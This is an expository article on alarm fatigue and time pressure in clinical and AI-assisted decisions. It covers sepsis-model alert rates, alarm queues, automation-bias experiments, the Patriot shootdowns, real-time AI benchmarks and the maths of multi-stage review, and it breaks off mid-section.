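The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using its first version when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
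| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, and about 12% of the alerts were correct.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment they might have changed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a likely reason. Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised.

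As with the Stanford score, a smaller share of this model's alerts would be correct where the event is rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, about 2% would be correct. For half to be correct at that prevalence, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 83% to 99.7%.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 stays in four US health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Even with this improvement, about three in four flagged stays in the best system did not involve sepsis.

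Prevalence doesn't explain all the differences between hospitals. MetroHealth in Cleveland had less sepsis than Michigan (1.8% of the stays analysed, compared with 4.1%), yet more of its alerts were correct (20%, compared with 13%). Its specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

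A hospital can catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but this also flags more patients who don't have sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. A threshold that caught 82% of cases also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis, and only 11% of flagged patients had sepsis.

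### How repeated checks add up

These figures count each stay once, but the software repeats its test every 15 minutes. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a ward with 30 patients would have about two false alarms a day with checks every four hours and about 29 with checks every 15 minutes. If the errors were also independent, a given patient's chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be 6% with six checks and 62% with 96 (1 − 0.99ⁿ for n checks).

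False alerts cluster in the same patients. In Wong and colleagues' study at Michigan, the median patient had 93 scores, and 96% of scores not followed by sepsis within four hours were below the alert threshold. If the errors had been independent, only about 2% of patients without sepsis would have gone through 93 scores without a false alert. In fact, 83% did. But a nurse whose patient has a chronic illness that resembles sepsis may see the same false alert all day.

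The workload depends on whether staff reassess a patient at every high score or only at the first. The University of Michigan reports that, with the first version of Epic's sepsis model, staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case if they responded only to the first alert. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) puts the number at 109 if they responded to every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

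Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap for the second version in three Massachusetts hospitals. They counted six false alerts for every true one when they evaluated stays, and 24 when they evaluated predictions. A hospital that chose the software based on the first figure could have a workload closer to the second.

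Continuous sensors create the same problem. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues (2025) cite their earlier finding that continuous monitoring produced seven times as many false alarms as periodic checks. In the newer data, from 1,529 patients on two Dutch wards, 51,842 of 10,074,490 monitored minutes were alarming, or 0.5%. That is about seven minutes per patient per day, or 3.7 hours a day on a ward with 30 patients. Many of those minutes presumably belonged to the same episodes, so staff would have faced fewer separate alarms than alarming minutes.

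### What happens when alerts queue

Suppose one nurse answers all the alerts and takes ten minutes over each, on average. The nurse can clear six an hour, so five an hour may look manageable. The standard formula for a queue of this kind gives the average time from an alert's arrival to its completion:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (6 − alerts per hour)

| Alerts per hour | Share of the nurse's time | Average time to completion | Average number of open alerts |
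|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 120 minutes | 11 |

The queue grows without limit if six or more alerts arrive an hour. Below that rate, alerts wait because arrival and handling times vary. If alerts arrived exactly every 11 minutes and each took exactly ten, no alert would wait. But when four arrive together, the last one waits half an hour, and a nurse who is busy 92% of the time has little spare time to catch up.

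The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short and a few long), and that the nurse has no other duties and never abandons an alert. It also describes the long-run average, which a queue may not reach within one shift. Real alerts tend to bunch more than the formula assumes. Tuttle and colleagues found that 13.6% of sepsis predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, so alerts increase when many patients are admitted at once.

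A long queue can use up all the warning time the software provides. At Emory Healthcare, another of the systems Wong and colleagues studied, half the correct alerts came less than 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. If each alert took two hours to clear, most of the patients correctly flagged would meet the criteria before staff had finished with them.

When a queue is this close to its limit, small changes have large effects. Cutting alerts from 5.5 to 5 an hour removes only 9% of them but halves the average time from 120 minutes to 60. At the original 5.5 alerts an hour, adding a second nurse to share the queue reduces the average time to about 13 minutes.

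### How people respond to alarms they don't trust

Few nurses would work through a two-hour queue in order. They skip alerts, and which ones they skip depends partly on how often earlier alerts were right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when 25% were true. The others tended to answer all the alarms or none.

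If clinicians treated the first Epic sepsis model this way and had no other information, they would respond to 12% of its alerts. Out of 100 patients with sepsis, 33 would trigger an alert, and clinicians would respond to about four of those 33.

Nurses usually have information besides the alarm itself. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a study in which nurses on a general children's unit did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they judged that the child needed nothing further. Earlier research had found up to 152 alarms per patient per day on such units, with as few as 1% clinically important. A low response rate can therefore reflect good judgement as well as fatigue.

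Nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia also sorted alarms by urgency. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that researchers analysed more than 500 hours of video of 38 nurses there. The nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about a minute and to less critical alarms in a little over ten minutes. They were faster when they had only one patient, when they were early in a shift, and when they had previously answered an alarm that needed action. The last finding fits Bliss and colleagues' result, but the videos can't show whether true alarms made the nurses faster or whether nurses with sicker patients were more alert anyway.

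This sorting fails when a real emergency looks like the usual false alarm. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Somebody had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover fully. According to the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, more than half of nurses silence or disable alarms.

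Training and reminders help somewhat. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before receiving a manual on alarm management and 47% afterwards. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* found response times 15% to 23% shorter with a simple reminder tool. But in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a project in two intensive care units, responses became no faster and may have slowed in one unit. Even after nurses received the manual, more than half of alarms got no effective response, so training seems unlikely to make up for a very large number of false alarms.

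### Alarm floods in control rooms

Industrial plants faced this problem decades before hospitals had predictive software. Under guidance from EEMUA, a British association of companies that run industrial plants, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator is acceptable and more than one a minute is unacceptable. The International Society of Automation's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, so a single child with 152 alarms a day would exceed EEMUA's acceptable average for everything one operator controls.

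The limits are averages, but alarms come in bursts during accidents. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at a Texaco refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. No one can read and act on an alarm every two or three seconds, so the alarm system was of very little use to them.

The best-known alarm flood happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. After the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

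The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind because they came in faster than it could print them. One operator told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

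It took the operators more than two hours to close a second valve and stop the leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Because of the misleading light and a high water-level reading, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Over a hundred alarms contributed to the accident by making it harder to find the few readings that would have contradicted that belief.

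### Ways to reduce the load, and what they cost

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to delay each one until the reading has stayed abnormal for some time. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have removed about 490,000 alarms and made the rest sound half a minute later. The main drawback is that babies whose oxygen drops often but briefly might never trigger an alarm.

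Longer waits are harder to justify. *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* (Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best combinations of threshold and duration in continuously monitored Danish patients. It scored each rule by AUROC, the probability that the rule ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the event above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For serious complications of any kind, standard thresholds scored 0.47 to 0.50 and the best new rules only 0.51.

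Rules for specific complications looked better. A heart rate above 104 for at least 36 minutes in a day scored 0.82 for breathing complications during monitoring. But Aagaard and colleagues tried 6,456 thresholds for specific complications, some of which had very few events, and tested the best ones on the same patients, so these rules will probably do worse on new patients. Some rules would also delay alerts dangerously. The best oxygen rule for complications in general required an hour with oxygen saturation below 84%, and a nurse should be at the bedside long before then.

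Another approach is to alert only when several signs are abnormal at once. Suppose two signs each give a false alarm in 2% of checks and each detect 80% of real events. If they are independent, requiring both reduces false alarms to 0.04% of checks but reduces detection to 64% of real events. A combined index can be less strict, because a large deviation in one sign can make up for a small one in another.

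Peelen and colleagues used such an index to get their low alarm rate of 0.5%, but their threshold may have been too high to register milder problems. That could explain why, across all patients, the number of minutes with an alarm was not related to how often clinicians took action. The two were moderately related only in the last 72 hours before a patient died, had emergency surgery or went to intensive care.

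Software can also pause alerts about a patient after sending one. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system that recalculates the risk of deterioration every 20 minutes and, after paging a nurse, sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. The pause was originally four hours, and Duke lengthened it while working with the nurses who receive the pages. It limits pages to about four a day per patient, however many of the 72 daily scores are high. But if the software pages a nurse at 8 am, the nurse finds nothing wrong, and the patient starts to deteriorate at 10 am, the software will not send another page until 2 pm.

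Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts but leave them just as inaccurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alerts suppressed later alerts in patients who then developed sepsis. The simulation may overstate the harm, since a nurse who has had one alert may watch that patient more closely during the silence. One compromise would be to end the silence early if the score rises well above the level that triggered the first alert.

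Sorting alerts into tiers lets staff answer the most urgent ones first. According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas Health, the group behind the 11-hospital study of the Epic Deterioration Index, divides the index's scores into green (0 to 30), yellow (31 to 59) and red (60 or more), and sends only red alerts to the rapid response team's phones.

In the queue example, with 5.5 alerts an hour, suppose a tenth of the alerts are red and the nurse always takes those next. Red alerts then take about 20 minutes on average instead of 120, and the others take about 131. This trade-off is worthwhile if the score ranks patients well. But a patient with sepsis whom the software puts in the lower, yellow tier waits longer than before, or indefinitely if nobody answers yellow alerts.

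A hospital can send alerts to people whose main job is to answer them. Duke's earlier warning score caused alarm fatigue among ward nurses and did not reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care. The new system instead pages the charge nurse of a dedicated patient response team, about 8.7 times a day. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, which gets 2.3 pages a day, a nurse from a similar team reads the patient's record, makes a brief bedside assessment and involves the physician only if there is a concern.

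Such teams cost money, and they can also have too much to watch. Cleveland Clinic runs a central unit whose staff watch heart monitors for many wards. *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives* reports that the unit monitored 99,048 patients over 13 months and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. That is still about 17 per unit per day. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites a study in which people responsible for more than 40 patients at once were significantly slower to identify serious heart rhythms. It also warns that remote staff can't look at the patient or fix a loose electrode, so somebody on the ward still has to check many of the alarms.

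Duke Regional Hospital planned from the start to set its alert thresholds using both test results and the number of assessments its nurses could manage. In the test, the system logged 119 notifications over three months before it went live. The hospital did not rely on them for care, and Duke compared them with what happened to the patients. With thresholds chosen this way, the number of patients the system misses depends on how many nurses the hospital employs as well as on the quality of the software.

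## What does time pressure do to the people and AI models in the loop?

Even a nurse with few alerts may have only seconds to judge one of them. A software recommendation can save time, but a hurried person has less chance to notice that it is wrong. In experiments, people under time pressure often rely more on software, which improves their decisions in some tasks and worsens them in others. A related problem affects AI models, because a situation can change while a model is still computing its recommendation.

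### An accurate aid and a two-second look

People typically make mistakes 20% to 30% of the time when deciding whether two photos show the same stranger. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer without seeing the photos again. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the participants knew this.

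| Viewing time | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy of final answers | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |

The figures for first answers are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. The aid helped most when people had only 2 seconds, and the difference from the gain at 10 seconds is statistically clear. Participants also changed their answers more often after the shortest look (17.7% of pairs) than after the longest (14.8%).

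The paper's title attributes this to greater reliance on the aid, but participants may have disagreed with the aid more often when hurried because more of their first answers were wrong. Hua and colleagues raise this possibility, and the table supports it. At all three viewing times, participants closed about half the gap between their own accuracy and the aid's 92.3%. They seem to have trusted the aid about equally at each viewing time and had more to gain from it when hurried.

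Participants with the aid still did worse than the aid alone, by 12 to 15 percentage points, because they overruled many of its correct answers. They also accepted some of its mistakes. On the pairs that the aid got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% from first to final answer after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. The difference between viewing times could be due to chance, since the aid made only two errors at each. On these pairs, participants switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time when their first answer was a guess, but only 7% of the time when they felt sure of it.

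An earlier version of the experiment showed a similar pattern but no statistically significant effect. It used an easier set of faces, so people may have done too well alone for the aid to help much.

### Less reliable advice

Most people in a hurry do well to follow an aid that is right 92% of the time, but pathologists in another experiment had a less dependable one. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) and a companion analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), describe how 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. The estimate matters because genetic tests can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells.

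Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. For half the images, a timer counted down from ten seconds, and the image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the others.

The model's advice improved the experts' performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more common and had no significant overall effect on accuracy. However, under time pressure the experts relied more on the advice, and wrong advice led to larger errors.

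Errors can grow larger without becoming more frequent because the answer is a percentage rather than a yes or no. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 40%, an expert's first estimate is 40%, and the model's is 70%. If the expert then moves to 50% or to 62%, either change counts as one overturned judgement, but the error at 62% is more than twice as large. The evidence for larger errors is only descriptive, so the study needs repeating with more experts.

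In the companion analysis, experts gave the model's estimate more weight when it was close to their own, even if both were wrong. Time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency, which surprised the researchers. The apparent weakening may be the same increase in reliance measured in another way. The researchers compared how much of the gap between an expert's first estimate and the model's remained in the final answer, and an expert who relies more on all advice leaves less of that gap.

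*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested people without special expertise on logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but weaker one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the recommendation before answering agreed with poor recommendations 51% of the time without timers and 56% with timers, a difference that could be due to chance.

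One reason for the unclear result was that people who had worked against a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. A second experiment therefore gave 316 new participants either a timer throughout or no timer. This time, people who saw the advice first agreed with significantly more of the poor recommendations when under pressure. They also worked faster than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, and were about as accurate overall. Their extra mistakes evidently had little effect on their overall accuracy because most of the advice was good.

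*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an experiment in which 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong about half the time. Participants answered, saw the advice and answered again. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds.

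People hurried more than the time limit required, taking about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 without the limit. One group saw explanations written by ChatGPT alongside the advice. Under the time limit, this group was less likely to accept advice that would have corrected a mistake and also less likely to reject wrong advice. They had become worse at telling good advice from bad, not simply more trusting, perhaps because ChatGPT could write an equally fluent explanation for either answer. In a statistical model that combined the conditions, time pressure was clearly associated only with failing to reject wrong advice.

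### When relying more is the right response

These results look contradictory, but a simple calculation accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a person is right with probability *h*, the aid is right with probability *a*, and the person adopts the aid's answer in a share *r* of cases, regardless of whether it is correct. Their accuracy is then

accuracy = *h* + *r* × (*a* − *h*)

Relying more on the aid (a larger *r*) raises accuracy if the aid is better than the hurried person and lowers it if the aid is worse. The table shows this for a person who is right 80% of the time without time pressure and 65% of the time with it.

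| Situation | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, ignores the aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unhurried, adopts half its answers | 85% | 75% | 70% |
| Hurried, ignores the aid | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Hurried, adopts half its answers | 77.5% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Hurried, adopts 80% of its answers | 85% | 69% | 61% |

The aid that is right 70% of the time harms the unhurried person and helps the hurried one. A hospital that tested it on unhurried physicians could reject software that would help during a busy night shift, while a hospital that tested it on hurried physicians could adopt software that would harm those with more time. More time can also help more than a good aid, since the hurried person who adopts half of the best aid's answers still does slightly worse than an unhurried person with no aid.

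Average accuracy can stay the same while oversight gets worse. With the best aid, an unhurried person who adopts half of its answers and a hurried person who adopts 80% both reach 85% accuracy. But the unhurried person rejects half of the aid's wrong answers, while the hurried person rejects only a fifth. This difference matters a lot if the person's job is to catch the aid's mistakes.

The formula leaves out any skill in choosing which answers to adopt, and Haduong and Smith's results suggest that pressure can reduce that skill. The timing of the pressure probably matters too. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look at the faces but not how long they could think about the aid's answer. Haduong and Smith's time limit covered both stages, which left less time to examine the advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance,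 depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began.

In these experiments, the aid received the same photo, image or text however hurried the person was. Emergency crews can't count on their information being unaffected by time pressure. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States for *From 911 to Hospital*. Nineteen described information becoming distorted as it passed from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One clinician had responded to several calls for abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest.

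An AI model that worked from the dispatcher's notes would inherit such errors. Ten of the clinicians worried that missing or mistaken entries would mislead an AI system, nine feared over-reliance or loss of skill, and four thought that using the software and checking its answers might take too long. The interviews did not measure performance, so they can't show how often any of this would happen, but they suggest that in an emergency the AI model and the person may fail together because they share a weakness.

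Many of the clinicians said that under stress they fall back on their training. Hou and colleagues also cite a simulation in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. In an ambulance, AI might therefore be more useful for recording events and their times than for offering a diagnosis, because recording would help with what people do worst under stress and leave them little to check.

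### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. The battery can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval.

On March 23, a battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq was watching for ballistic missiles when a British Tornado flew towards it on the way back from a mission. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

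Several safeguards had failed before that minute began. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder did not respond, probably because of a power failure, and nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms.

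The crew therefore had almost no information of their own to check the software's classification. More time would probably have helped, because the board concluded that the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Similarly, a short wait protects patients with implanted defibrillators from unnecessary shocks. But the Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

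On April 2, 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the system's performance. It found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to consider each target. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles over about a month, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

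About two of every eleven targets were friendly aircraft, even though two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of only about one in 20,000. The share was that high because real missiles were rare, as sepsis is on a ward. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. Without those changes, a second person looking at the same screen for the same minute would have added little.

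### AI models in a world that keeps moving

The Patriot's software classified targets almost instantly, so it was the people who were short of time. Many current AI models instead reason at length in text before they act, which can use up much of the available time.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 50 games and web tasks that continue while the model computes its next action, such as steering a snake or bidding in an auction. The best success rate was 44%. The most reliable model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three attempts on only 36% of the tasks.

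Time pressure caused most of the difficulty. When Tang and colleagues paused the environment while the models were thinking, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. In real time, they completed 14% and 24%. Slow servers explain part of this loss. To remove their effect, the researchers ran a third version in which time advanced by one second for every 64 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model produced. The two models then completed 30% and 34%, still less than half their rate in the paused environment.

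More reasoning can therefore improve a model's decisions, but it also takes time. Setting GPT-5.6 Sol to reason more raised its success rate from 42% to 58% with the clock paused but lowered it from 16% to 8% in real time. The trade-off differs between models, and Kimi-K3 improved from 24% to 36% with more reasoning even when every token took up time.

In a comparison with 27 participants, people succeeded in 72% of game attempts, compared with 32% for the best model. On the web tasks, people succeeded in 7% of attempts, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. People acted about every 0.9 seconds on average and the models every 3 to 11 seconds, which matters most in a fast game. On the web tasks, people may have needed more time to read and understand unfamiliar rules. Neither a person nor a model is therefore always the faster part of a loop.

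An AI judge reviewed the 2,326 failed runs and assigned one main cause to each. It attributed 41% of the failures to the time pressure itself, which took three forms.

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating too long | 19% | In the board game Gomoku, with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds |
| Acting when it should wait, or waiting when it should act | 13% | GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, waited a second and crashed |
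| Losing track of changes | 9% | GPT-5.6 Sol closed a cancelled cruise to bookings, then missed an update that reopened it |

The exact split is uncertain because many runs probably failed for more than one reason. Most of the other failures were incomplete runs or errors in operating the interface, so a faster model would not fix everything.

Answering faster can also replace one kind of failure with another. Three models in the test had no adjustable reasoning effort and answered quickly. Excessive deliberation caused only 0.7% of their failures, but acting or waiting at the wrong moment caused 26%, about twice the share for the slower models. One of the three fast models, Jev 1.13, responded in less than a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts.

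### Training a model to answer in time

Language models usually learn to reason in settings where nothing changes until they act. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, November 2026) described a way to train them in settings that keep changing while they reason. The researchers used a small language model and two simple games, Snake and Frogger. In Frogger, a frog has to cross a road without being hit by a car.

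The researchers made three changes to the usual training. The game kept moving while the model reasoned, so a slow answer could lose the game. The model also received each new position while it was reasoning and could revise its move before acting. The pace increased gradually, from one update every 1,600 tokens to as often as one every 50. In Snake at the fastest pace, a model with ordinary training earned 2% of the available reward. Training on games that kept moving raised this to 55%, updates during reasoning raised it to 60%, and the gradual increase in pace raised it to 85%.

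The table compares how models trained in three different ways did on a version of Frogger they had not practised, in which the frog also has to return to where it started.

| Training | Won at a slow pace (400 tokens per update) | Won at a fast pace (50 tokens per update) | Lost at the fast pace while still thinking | Lost at the fast pace through a bad move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 49.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
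| Fixed limit on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Real-time training | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

A fixed limit forced the model to act on time, but at the fast pace it mostly acted badly. Real-time training worked better because the model learned when taking longer to decide was worth the risk. The model trained this way still lost almost a third of the fast games, most often because a car arrived before it had decided.

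Schneider and colleagues note that their method requires control over the pace of the training environment, which nobody has in the physical world. A hospital can't slow a patient's sepsis so that a model can practise, though a simulator could slow a simulated case. They also tested only one small model and measured time in tokens rather than seconds. The training also cannot protect a model from a faulty sensor.

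### A fast model that hands over to a slower one

Another approach is to let a fast model act by default and call on a slower one when the fast one gets stuck. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a fast model called Jev, which chooses from a list of possible actions without reasoning in text. If Jev proposes an action that it has already taken twice in the same observed situation, the software blocks the action and hands control to a larger language model. The larger model takes up to two actions and then returns control to Jev.

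In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave but had stored the tomato there before cooling it. It then repeatedly examined, opened and closed the microwave. When Jev tried for the third time to examine the microwave in the same state, the larger model took over, opened the door and took out the tomato. Jev finished the task seven steps later. Without help, it continued until it reached the 100-step limit.

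Yu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of text-based tasks, with seven different larger models.

| Tasks | Jev alone | Jev with help, average of seven models | Time saved compared with using the larger model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.6% | 98.6% | 67% |
| Finding items with a map | 39.0% | 99.1% | 31% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 84.1% | 53% |

By itself, blocking the repeated actions raised success on the map tasks only to 62%, because Jev often replaced the blocked action with another unhelpful one. The timing of the help also seems to matter. Success on the map tasks was 99% when repetition triggered the call to a larger model, but 74% when the researchers called it in at random moments about as often. However, the random version handed control to the larger model for only one action at a time, which may account for some of the difference.

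A handover triggered by repetition cannot prevent a mistake that ruins the task the first time. In the cooking tasks, a wrong step can permanently destroy an ingredient. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking tasks when it chose every action but only 83 when it shared control with Jev, and all 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev. An insulin pump or a defibrillator could also cause irreversible harm with a single action, before any repetition triggers a handover.

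The method also delays the switch to the larger model, since Jev has to take the same action twice first. The delay did little harm in these tasks because nothing happens until the player moves. In Frogger, a car could hit the frog before the larger model took over. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a check before irreversible actions, which would probably have saved many of the ruined meals. But the check also takes time, so it would help only when the action can be safely delayed.

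## Do reviewers notice when an earlier stage has gone wrong?

A check before an irreversible action takes time and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a decision passes through five stages, each right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chain is right 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of the time. If each stage also has a reviewer who catches and corrects 80% of its errors, each stage is right 99.6% of the time and the chain 98%. But if the reviewers also overturn 1% of the correct outputs, the chain is right only 93% of the time. If they overturn more than about 1.6%, the chain is less accurate than it would be without them.

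### When a review does more good than harm

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then

change in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*

The review helps only if the errors caught outnumber the correct outputs spoiled. Correct outputs are usually far more common than errors, so even a small *s* matters. The table shows the limit for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

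| Accuracy before review | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Largest share of correct outputs the reviewer can spoil without net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 8.9% |
| 98% | 16 | 1.6% |
| 99.5% | 4 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre system can therefore make a very good one worse.

Where the review takes place also matters. A single reviewer at the end of the chain, with the same skills (80% of errors caught, 1% of correct outputs spoiled), would raise the chain's accuracy from 90% to 97%, compared with 93% for five reviewers along the way. The final reviewer has only one chance to spoil each result. But by then an early error may already have caused harm, and it may be harder to recognise.

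The rule counts all mistakes equally. If a missed case of sepsis does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, a reviewer who catches one missed case can order up to nine unnecessary courses and still reduce the total harm.

### Mistakes that the reviewer shares

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any error. If half the errors come from something that also misleads the reviewer, such as another patient's blood results in the record, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those, the overall catch rate falls from 80% to 45%. If each reviewer also spoils 1% of correct outputs, the chain is correct 90.0% of the time with five such reviewers, slightly less than the 90.4% without them.

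Physicians and AI models seem to share many mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant ran during every consultation but displayed possible diagnoses in only about half, so the researchers also knew what it would have suggested in the rest.

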